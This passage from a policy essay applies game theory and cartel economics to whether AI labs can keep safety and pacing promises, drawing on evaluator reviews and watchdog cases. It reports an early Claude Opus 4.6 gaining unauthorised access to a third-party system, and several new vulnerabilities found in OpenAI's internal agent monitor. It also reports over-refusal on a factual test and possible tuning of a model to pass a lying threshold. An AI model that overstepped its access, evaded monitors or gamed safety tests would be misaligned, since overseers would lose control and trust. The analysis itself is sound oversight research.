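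When news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second. They may continue past the ceiling for a while, each hoping the other will stop first. As the average delay in news gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

### How much trust stopping requires

Delay does more harm when a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is rational with probability p, and otherwise belongs to a "crazy" type that keeps developing whatever happens. They measure trust by the odds, p / (1 − p), and in their main case find three zones:

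- **Low trust:** No firm ever stops, even if both are in fact rational, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust:** Rational firms may all stop immediately, or nobody may ever stop. No firm is willing to stop first without knowing that its rival is stopping too.
- **High trust:** Stopping immediately is still an equilibrium, and stopping first is now worth the risk. The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If the odds are twice the threshold, that is 25 per cent.

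At some levels of trust, faster news about a rival's actions makes matters worse before it helps. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Both plan to stop today, but either could instead keep going until it sees that the other has stopped.

If the average delay is three units of time, this caution lowers the firm's payoff against a rational rival from 10 to 4.6, because the race goes on until the news arrives. Against a rival that never stops, it raises the payoff from 0.74 to 1.18, because the cautious firm has not let itself fall behind. On balance, the firm does better to stop as planned.

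If the average delay falls to one unit, checking first brings 6.9 against a rational rival instead of 4.6, which makes it the better choice. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops. Stopping first in the hope that the rival will see it and follow is still too risky with so little trust, and every equilibrium now ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56, because the rival then responds quickly enough.

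With these parameters, faster news is harmful at first only if p is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Below that range the firms cannot agree to stop together, and above it stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreement to stop together breaks down. These percentages are low because the hazard is extreme. With a less dangerous technology, each firm would need more trust in its rival before stopping.

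The assumption that fits AI least well is that stopping is final, since a lab that halts a training run can restart it the next day. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can resume. The threat of resuming might then support an earlier stop, or it might keep a race going past the ceiling.

They also consider a danger that persists after development ends, for instance because models already in use could cause the disaster. In that case, faster growth in the risk restrains the firms, but a uniformly higher level of risk prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less future profit to protect.

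### Three labs and a prize for the winner

Neither of these models includes a prize for arriving first, but Gan adds one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race covers the takeoff period, which runs from the first model that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab permanently sets the share of its computing power that goes to making models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

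With more capability research, advanced AI arrives sooner, but safety knowledge has less time to accumulate, so the danger rises in Gan's baseline. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If they survive, each lab is worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. In the baseline, κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5.

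Gan then asks how much safer one more month has to make the world before a lab will accept the delay. Call this reduction in danger V, measured as the fall in the industry's total hazard over the takeoff period if every lab took a month longer. Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers waiting:

1. Only one lab in N is slowing down, and its models carry 1/N of the danger. Waiting therefore reduces the total hazard by V/N.
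2. Waiting postpones everything the lab hopes to earn by a month. This costs r, the monthly discount rate.
3. Waiting also lowers the lab's chance of winning, which was 1/N, by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N).
4. The prize makes up a share π = Π / (Π + NB) of what the whole industry stands to gain. As a proportion of the lab's expected value, the lost chance of winning therefore costs κ(N − 1)π/N.
5. The lab accepts the delay if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle: **V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**.

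If one rule slowed all the labs equally, no lab's chance of winning would change and the labs together would count the whole reduction in danger, so the hurdle would be just r.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and a prize share of one half, the racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month, 1/33 as high.

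| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

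The common rule amounts to almost halting capability research and relying on growth in computing power for further progress. This is much more drastic than anything the labs endorsed in September 2026. A one-year delay, which is closer to what they might accept, would still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Most of these numbers are based on judgement. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumed the size of the prize and that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then set κ to the value that would lead them to choose that share. The 8.3 per cent therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race as fast as the one Gan assumed, and is not a measurement of how strongly labs want to race.

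If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the method fails because the labs would use more than half their computing power for research even without a contest. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

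If one of the three labs acts alone and cuts its capability research to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Even this reduction depends on the size of the prize. When the labs are nearly level, rivals respond to one lab's small cut by slowing down if the prize is large relative to B, and by speeding up if it is small.

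**The White House Accord.** Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it lets each lab choose its own speed and so leaves the hurdle unchanged. Its audits could still reduce danger by making labs do more safety work. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent in the model, the labs put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 per cent.

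The conclusion about speed seems sound, but the estimate for audits is probably too pessimistic. Labs that spend 25 per cent on safety and 75 per cent on research have nothing left for serving customers. They can do this in the model because Gan leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff period, but it would ruin a real lab.

Gan finds one arrangement in which labs would slow down without a binding limit. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by speeding up. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would take the whole danger into account. The hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule. But labs would still be tempted to withhold some findings, so the promise to publish would itself need enforcing. Foreign rivals could also read whatever the labs published.

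### Why the models disagree about a voluntary pledge

Gan states that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common pace would not hold. At that pace, another month of delay brings a benefit of only 0.25 per cent, but a lab acting for itself would require 8.3 per cent to wait that long, so each lab would speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that firms can sustain pacing without an outside enforcer when the hazard is high enough.

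The main reason for the disagreement is that Gan's labs cannot retaliate against one that breaks the pledge, because each chooses its research share once and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. Suppose each lab's expected value is 100 when all three keep to the common pace. Using Gan's figures in the payoff formula, a lab that alone went back to spending 50 per cent on research would have an expected value of about 141, so it would gain by breaking the pledge. If all three went back to racing, each lab's expected value would be only about 30. Labs that could see a breach and respond in time could therefore threaten one another with a large loss.

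Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, supports this reading. In its model, two countries can monitor each other and respond to cheating, and a voluntary pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Gan calculates that the pause could hold until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9 if monitoring cost half as much as in the main example, and could not hold even at the start if it cost twice as much. Racing remains an equilibrium throughout, as it does in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

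The models also differ on whether the race can end before rivals retaliate. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* earn profits indefinitely unless disaster strikes, whereas Gan's labs compete for a prize that one of them wins at the end of the takeoff period. If the first lab to reach some level of capability wins a lasting advantage, pacing is therefore likely to be more fragile than Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs imply. Their model is the better guide if customers can easily switch to whichever lab has the best AI that month.

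All three models also assume that the labs know the hazard and agree on it. Real labs do not, and their disagreement matters because the case for pacing depends on the danger being high. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, a firm that believed the effective hazard was 0.4 rather than 0.9 would expect to earn more by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival did, so the threat of a race would not deter it.

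## Finding out who has broken a promise

The calculations so far assume that a breach stays hidden for a fixed time, after which every lab knows about it and who committed it. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler assumed that cheating is harder to detect. He took it for granted that cartel members want to keep prices high, and asked how any of them could tell that another was secretly offering discounts. The seller hides the discount, and so does the customer who wants to keep getting it.

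A cartel member has to infer secret discounts from its own sales. It can check whether it is losing more regular customers than chance would explain, or whether one rival is winning more than its share of new ones. The inference is stronger when there are few sellers and many small buyers, because a single lost order proves little. Stigler thought sealed bids for government contracts, opened in public with every bidder's price read out, were the ideal way to catch a price-cutter. A lab's public release of a model is about as visible as an opened bid, but its use of an unreleased model to speed up its own research is harder for rivals to detect, much like a secret discount.

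### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models collusion among firms that never get conclusive evidence of cheating. The firms can see the market price but not one another's output, and the price falls if a firm produces too much but also if demand is weak. They cooperate until the price drops below an agreed trigger, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then cooperate again.

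In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that a low price must be due to weak demand. They still punish one another when the price is low, because otherwise cheating would be safe.

The earlier example, with C = 10 (all comply), D = 16 (cheating alone), P = 6 (all race) and d = 0.97, can show how much the labs lose when they never learn who cheated. Suppose they see only an alarm, such as a rival's model turning out better than the agreed pace should allow. The alarm comes with probability a in a quarter when all labs comply and b in a quarter when one cheats. After an alarm, all the labs race for T quarters.

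1. Let L be the present value of what each lab loses when an alarm sets off a race. Cheating brings D − C at once and makes an alarm more likely by b − a, so a lab stays honest if d(b − a)L ≥ D − C.
2. The race costs each lab C − P in each of T quarters. Discounting turns T quarters into S = (1 − dᵀ) / (1 − d). Allowing for the false alarms that would have interrupted cooperation in any case, L = S(C − P) / (1 + daS).
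3. Let a be 10 per cent and b 60 per cent. If the race lasts four quarters, the expected penalty for cheating is 5.4, which is less than the gain of 6. If it lasts five, the penalty is 6.3 and the promise holds.

Cooperation then lasts ten quarters on average before a false alarm sets off five quarters of racing. The labs spend a third of their time racing even though none ever cheats, and average profit falls from 10 to about 8.7. If false alarms occur in more than about 22 per cent of honest quarters, even the threat of permanent racing does not deter cheating. Unlike a price war, which hurts only the firms in it, these races would also expose the public to the danger the promise was meant to prevent.

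### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The best-known test of this theory uses the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast and operated openly before the United States had a federal antitrust law. The committee gave each railway a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures on what each had carried. But a railway could secretly pay rebates to shippers, and shares also varied by chance, so a rival that lost traffic could not be sure why.

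Porter tested the theory in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983) with 328 weeks of data, from the start of 1880 to the spring of 1886. The data covered the rate for shipping grain, the tonnage, when ships could use the Great Lakes, and when new railways entered. He estimated supply and demand together, using a statistical method that sorted the weeks into two groups by how the railways were pricing. He could compare the result with trade press reports of price wars.

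By the press reports, the cartel was cooperating in 62 per cent of weeks and fighting in the rest. The main price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885. Prices were about 66 per cent higher in the cooperative weeks than in the others, and tonnage about a third lower, after allowing for the season and the entry of new firms. Weak demand alone would not produce that pattern, since it lowers prices and tonnage together.

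Glenn Ellison re-examined the same railways in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994). He let the chance of a price war in any week depend on whether one was already under way and on signals the railways could have seen. Wars were more likely to start after one railway had carried an unexpectedly large share of the traffic, which gave some support to Green and Porter. He also found some signs of secret price cuts, which should not occur if the threat of a price war works perfectly.

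The railways sold a nearly uniform service and had weekly figures, yet they spent more than a third of the period in price wars. Labs have no weekly count of one another's computing power or research progress, but they could let someone inspect both.

### A record-keeper with no power to punish

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast explained how an observer who cannot coerce anyone can keep traders honest. Their setting is the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant towns often met only once. A cheated merchant could not punish the cheat by refusing to trade again, and the cheat's next trading partner had no way of knowing what had happened.

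The model adds a private judge, the law merchant, who keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Each trade goes through these steps:

1. Before dealing, each trader may pay a fee, Q, to ask the law merchant whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade. Each gains 1 if both are honest. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains α, which is more than 1, and the partner suffers a loss.
3. A victim may complain, at some cost, but only if he made the query first.
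4. The law merchant finds out what happened and may order the cheat to pay damages, J.
5. The cheat may refuse to pay. The law merchant cannot force him, and simply records the judgment as unpaid.

Traders make the query because traders who skip it lose the right to complain, and a partner who knows this will cheat them. They refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment because that person has no reputation left to protect and would cheat them anyway. Shunning a cheat is therefore in each trader's own interest.

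The damages must be at least as large as the gain from cheating (J ≥ α − 1), large enough to make complaining worthwhile for the victim, and small enough that a cheat would rather pay them than lose all future trade (J ≤ d(1 − Q) / (1 − d)). If α is 2, Q is 0.1 and d is 0.9, any damages between 1 and 8.1 will work, provided they cover the cost of a complaint.

The historical account is in doubt. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the Champagne fairs depended on public courts and on the rulers who ran them. The model's logic does not depend on what happened at the fairs, but they are weaker evidence that a private record can replace a court than people often suppose.

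An outside evaluator could keep the record of labs' broken promises, but getting others to consult it would be harder. No cloud provider, corporate customer or rival lab has to check with an evaluator before dealing with a lab, and none loses anything by failing to do so. The law merchant also simply says whether a trader has an unpaid judgment, while AI evaluators mostly publish long assessments that a customer would have to interpret.

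### What rivals can see of each promise

The five kinds of promise compare as follows.

| Kind of promise | What a rival can observe | How late | How certainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Whether the document exists and what it contains | The same day; months if the contents mislead | Very, for a missing document; hardly at all for its accuracy |
| Sharing information | Only what it receives | Perhaps never | Poorly, because silence may mean there was nothing to share |
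| Admitting evaluators | Whether they are there, and what they disclose about their access | Days to months | Well for their presence, less well for what they were able to see |
| Holding back a release | The release itself, but not the lab's internal use of the model | The same day for a release; months for a failed safeguard | Well for the release, poorly for whether the safeguards were adequate |
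| Pacing | The scores of released models, and any estimate an evaluator publishes | Months | Poorly |

A lab can be less frank in a published document than in the version it keeps. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public learned of this about twelve weeks after the report came out, and only because Anthropic had let METR read the private version.

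Rivals see a release on the day it happens, but they cannot easily tell whether the lab met its own conditions for releasing. OpenAI, for example, reported fixing a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and confirming the fix with its own external testing campaigns, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final version (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026).

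Even the lab itself may not know that it has broken a promise. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic also found in August 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system in January. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident. Staff came across the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

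These were accidents, and a lab that broke a promise on purpose would presumably hide it better. Even so, the lags of seven and eleven months were both longer than two quarters, which was already too long in the earlier example where the rivalry had a 25 per cent chance of ending each quarter. The January incident also suggests that preparing for evaluators' visits can make a lab search its own records properly, a benefit that none of the models above includes.

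Promises about pacing are the hardest to check, even from inside a lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

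They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On the main benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

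Suppose the labs had agreed that none would go faster than one and a half times its historical rate. METR's best estimate would be above that limit, but its range would include rates within it. Like Green and Porter's firms, rivals would have to choose between punishing a lab that might be innocent and not punishing one that probably cheated. A limit on something easier to count, such as the computing power used in a training run, would cause fewer false alarms, but a lab could still speed up in ways the limit didn't cover.

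### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. The evaluators were to have offices, access badges and company laptops, and to check the training process as well as finished models. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

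Anthropic began within five weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices.

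The following month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counted this as the start of keeping the promise and proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. But the promise was for evaluators who stay, so a few weeks of access is only a partial test of it.

The access METR reported having at OpenAI that autumn was narrower. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. This was a real inspection of a safeguard, but it covered only one system for a fixed period.

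The value of access depends on what evaluators may publish. The older terms applied to METR's review of 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

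The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a rival that had read only the public report would have overestimated that monitoring.

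*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the newer terms. Anthropic can still redact non-public information. For the assessment of research speed, it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

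Anthropic's reason for redacting is fair, and it reflects a general difficulty with pacing. The facts that would prove to a rival that a lab has slowed down would often also help the rival catch up. An evaluator can avoid this problem as the law merchant did, by seeing everything and announcing only a verdict. But rivals then have to trust the verdict without the evidence, so the evaluator's judgement and independence matter much more.

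Some verdicts may also come too late to stop anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If crossing the threshold had obliged Anthropic to pause, rivals would have learned only then that it might have broken its promise.

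### Labs testing one another

Rivals can also do some of the checking. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated requests on subjects such as drug synthesis and bioweapons, but judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

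A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, and two competitors might agree to go easy on each other. The published results contained both praise and criticism, which is mildly reassuring about both risks. But the exercise covered models already on sale, so it could not prevent a bad release. It also did not cover whether either lab was following its safety framework or how fast it was developing its next model.

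This kind of access is delicate between competitors. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had breached its terms of service, but said it would keep allowing access for safety testing.

In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. He compared this to how airlines and aircraft makers have cooperated on safety for decades, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. His remarks do not establish that the three labs inspect one another. If they only exchange research and warnings, the partnership may make each lab safer without helping any of them catch a broken promise.

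### Whether an evaluator can be independent of the lab that admits it

Critics object that a lab will not admit an evaluator who might seriously hurt it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic, but concedes that part of this argument is conjecture.

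The arrangement's biggest weakness is that Anthropic can end it at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's staff know that their access depends on Anthropic's consent.

There is a fairly good answer to the concern that evaluators depend on labs for money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. It discloses its free use of models and any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. In the six months to August 2026 it secured commitments of about $71 million, so it does not need any lab's fees to survive. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess.

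METR has also criticised the labs that let its staff in. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the autumn reviews were at least as critical of the evidence. Anthropic let METR's staff in despite these criticisms.

But in all the reviews of Anthropic described here, METR agreed with the company that the present risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that a lab must hold back a valuable model. The less favourable terms METR worked under at OpenAI give some idea of the pressure an evaluator might face. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was bound by a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

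In Milgrom, North and Weingast's model, the law merchant could take bribes, but he stays honest if he earns enough from future queries, which would stop if traders lost faith in him. METR's standing with donors, governments and other labs gives it a similar reason not to flatter Anthropic. The comparison is weaker for the lab, because a trader who avoids the law merchant cannot find an honest partner, whereas a lab that dismissed its evaluators would keep its customers unless they chose to leave.

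Two changes could deter a lab from dismissing its evaluator. First, several labs could use the same evaluator, so that a lab that withdrew would stand out. METR has tried this once, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Second, someone other than the lab could choose the evaluator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed federal rules under which a rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. That would answer much of Gyges's objection, but it needs a law. Without one, the labs would have to agree among themselves on who assigns the evaluators, and treat a lab that turned its evaluator away as having broken its promise.

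## Reputation with customers, staff, investors and governments

An evaluator's finding harms a lab only if groups the lab depends on act on it. Customers can buy from a competitor, staff can resign, investors can sell their shares, and governments can award their contracts elsewhere.

### What a cheating firm has to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, firms sell goods whose quality buyers cannot check before buying, such as cloth that may or may not fade. No court enforces the seller's promises, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. If a firm cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next period and never again trust it to supply high quality.

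Even this is not enough if competition has pushed the price of good cloth down to the cost of making it, because an honest firm then earns no profit worth protecting. A firm can make more by selling poor cloth once at the price of good cloth, even if it then loses every customer. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, so nobody makes good cloth. A firm keeps its word only if its price includes a premium that it would lose by cheating.

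Let Q be the yearly profit that an honest firm earns from the premium, S the extra profit it could make by cheating for one year, and r the interest rate. A profit of Q in every later year is worth Q / r, so the firm stays honest if:

**S < Q / r**

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, cheating pays only if it immediately brings in more than 20 years' worth of honest profit. This is the earlier condition for a self-enforcing agreement when cheating is detected after one period and the cheater then loses all its trade, so P is zero.

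A higher premium also makes cheating more profitable while it lasts. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still keeps a firm honest unless it can expand its output enormously when it cheats. At 5 per cent interest, the increase would have to be more than 20 times its normal output. They add that spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as brand advertising, shows buyers that the firm has something to lose. By that reasoning, Anthropic's reputation for caution should make its promises more credible, provided that the reputation brings in business.

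The calculation assumes that buyers learn of the breach, care about it and can go elsewhere. If such buyers account for only a fraction f of a firm's profit, the condition becomes S < fQ / r. For a lab that needs a return of 13 per cent a year, as in the earlier example, breaking a promise that would drive away every customer pays only if it brings in almost eight years' profit. If the customers who would leave account for a tenth of its profit, about nine months' profit is enough. Klein and Leffler likewise note that forgetful buyers and uninformed newcomers increase the gain from cheating, so the premium has to be higher.

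Frontier labs have large future profits at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported in September that Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Investors would pay that much only if they expected very large profits. Whether reputation can enforce a safety promise therefore depends mostly on f.

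### Four disputed cases

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four of its cases and what the companies said in their defence.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Midas, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. The introduction to OpenAI's safety report said the company was activating the associated safeguards, but page 29 conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In response to Midas's criticism, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI says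 it has no robust way to measure that ability, so on its own reading, whether the safeguards are required depends on a test it cannot reliably run. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

On 12 February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told Midas that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Midas suspects that the updated Deep Think had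 been running on this newer model, which would mean that the public used it for seven days before Google announced it.

xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. The framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time. A result so close to the limit may mean that the published number had some influence on xAI, or that the company tuned the model to pass.

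Midas objects to a change in Anthropic's rules. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Anthropic staff on why the company dropped that promise but quotes no reply about the compliance framework.

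Midas wants stricter rules and chose these cases itself, so the cases cannot show how often labs break their promises. The xAI case is the clearest, because the framework set a numerical limit and the model exceeded it. In the OpenAI and Google cases, an ordinary customer would have to study a technical policy and decide whose reading to believe. Buyers in Klein and Leffler's economic model don't face this problem, because everyone agrees on what counts as poor quality.

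### Grades for the whole industry

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is easier for customers and others to use. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using mostly public evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts graded against absolute standards and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the results.

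| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | F |

The three leading labs got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

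The grades reflect the reviewers' opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The French company Mistral objected that the method penalises companies like itself, which let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, so the four that did not probably received lower grades. The finding about pause promises depends less on opinion, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

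Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that hardly any companies had been willing to take part in the survey at first, but that it was already affecting discussions inside the companies. If he is right, some labs care about their grades even when no customer has left over them. But the four that did not respond (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) were all among the bottom five, so a published ranking seems to have the least influence on the companies that most need to improve.

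### Customers

Customers could in principle learn of each of Midas's cases, but most had little reason to care. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller of bad cloth cheats the person who buys it. A programmer who paid for GPT-5.3-Codex got a strong coding model whether or not OpenAI had put the right safeguards around it. If missing safeguards led to a disaster, most of the victims would be other people.

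A customer who did care would also have trouble finding a better supplier. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers can always switch to an honest firm. But by the summer of 2026, all four leading American labs had weakened their promises to pause, and the best overall grade in the index was a C+.

Gallagher mentions no customer who left a company over any of the four cases. This is weak evidence that breaches don't drive customers away, because customers seldom announce why they switch. To measure how a breach affects sales, a researcher would need each lab's sales before and after it, and a way to separate its effect from that of the new models that labs release every few weeks.

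Some safety failures harm the buyer directly. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files will suffer if the agent goes beyond its instructions or lies about what it has done. Fear of losing customers should therefore discourage a lab from selling an unreliable agent much more than from skipping a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

### Staff

Employees are better placed than customers to punish a lab. They see unreleased models and internal tests, rival labs want to hire them, and many joined because they worry about the risks.

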